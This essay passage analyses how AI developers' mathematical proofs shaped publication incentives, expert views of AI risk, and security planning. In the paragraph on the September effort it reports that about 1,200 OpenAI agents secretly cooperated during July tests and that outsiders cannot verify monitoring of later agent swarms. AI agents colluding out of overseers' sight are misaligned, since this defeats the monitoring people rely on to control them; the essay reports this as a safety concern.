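Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing first is worth 100 to a research team, and that six more weeks of work on the paper would raise that value to 120. If a rival publishes during those weeks, the team gets only 30. The team should wait if the chance of a rival publishing first is below about 22%, and publish immediately if it is higher. A rumor that reaches a well-equipped rival can easily push the chance above that level, and then the public gets a worse paper sooner. Buckmaster and Alpöge were in roughly this position.

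They could have protected their claim by publishing a cryptographic hash of the checked proof, as Anthropic did with its unreleased vulnerability reports. The hash would have shown that they had the proof in August without revealing the method. But it would not have stopped OpenAI from publishing first, and many mathematicians would still credit whoever published a readable argument.

A mathematical result from an AI developer often also serves as a preannouncement of a model. OpenAI said it wanted to inform people about "what to expect from upcoming models". It does not intend to claim the $1 million prize, which is less than it spent on the proof. The proof was credible evidence of an unreleased model's ability, because a developer that was bluffing could not have produced it. But it showed what the model could do with 10,000 agents and a very large budget, and few customers will use the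 model that way.

This also explains why OpenAI would publish a proof just after Anthropic had published one of the same result. A company that comes second by four hours has still shown customers and investors that it is not behind, even though a mathematician in the same position may get much less of the credit.

### Effects on views of risk and on developers' plans

The results changed some experts' opinions of what AI can do. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that his earlier posts had not done justice to the magnitude of events, which he had called a "terrifying rollercoaster" the day before. But the VP and VNP proofs raised his confidence that P differs from NP, the most famous open question in his field, only from 95% to 96%. Tao worried mainly about the effect on mathematics. He wrote that even a rumor could now "trigger a massive amount of AI-powered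 effort", which gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. These are the views of two prominent people, and no survey shows whether the proofs led officials or the public to see AI as more dangerous.

The evidence about developers' plans is thinner. OpenAI ended its Navier–Stokes announcement by saying that its goals "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". On September 6, the day after the agents found the proof, its chief scientist had called for slower scaling, so he may well have had the result in mind. But OpenAI had already paused some development in August, for other reasons. There is no public evidence that the Olympiad scores or the VP and VNP proofs changed either company's safety testing or release plans.

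The September effort deserves more attention from people concerned with safety. OpenAI had started training the new model only on August 28, ten days after announcing the pause in some of its development. METR had just reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had secretly cooperated during the July tests. Within about a day of hearing a rumor, OpenAI began running large groups of agents on the new model, this time with permission to communicate. The company says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation throughout, but outsiders cannot check this from the proof.

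A later rumor may have affected security planning more than any published proof. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, people speculated that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used online. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that the actual result, announced that Monday, was an attack on a little-used encryption method, and that the attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said Anthropic had "irresponsibly let a rumor mill run amok".

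AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news digest that labels the story a rumor, cites a Washington Post report that technology companies sped up encryption upgrades after the National Security Agency warned them about an unpublished AI discovery. If the report is right, the companies acted on a result they could not check. Upgrading early does fairly little harm if the warning proves wrong. Anthropic could still have ended the public speculation days earlier by saying it had not found a way to factor large numbers.
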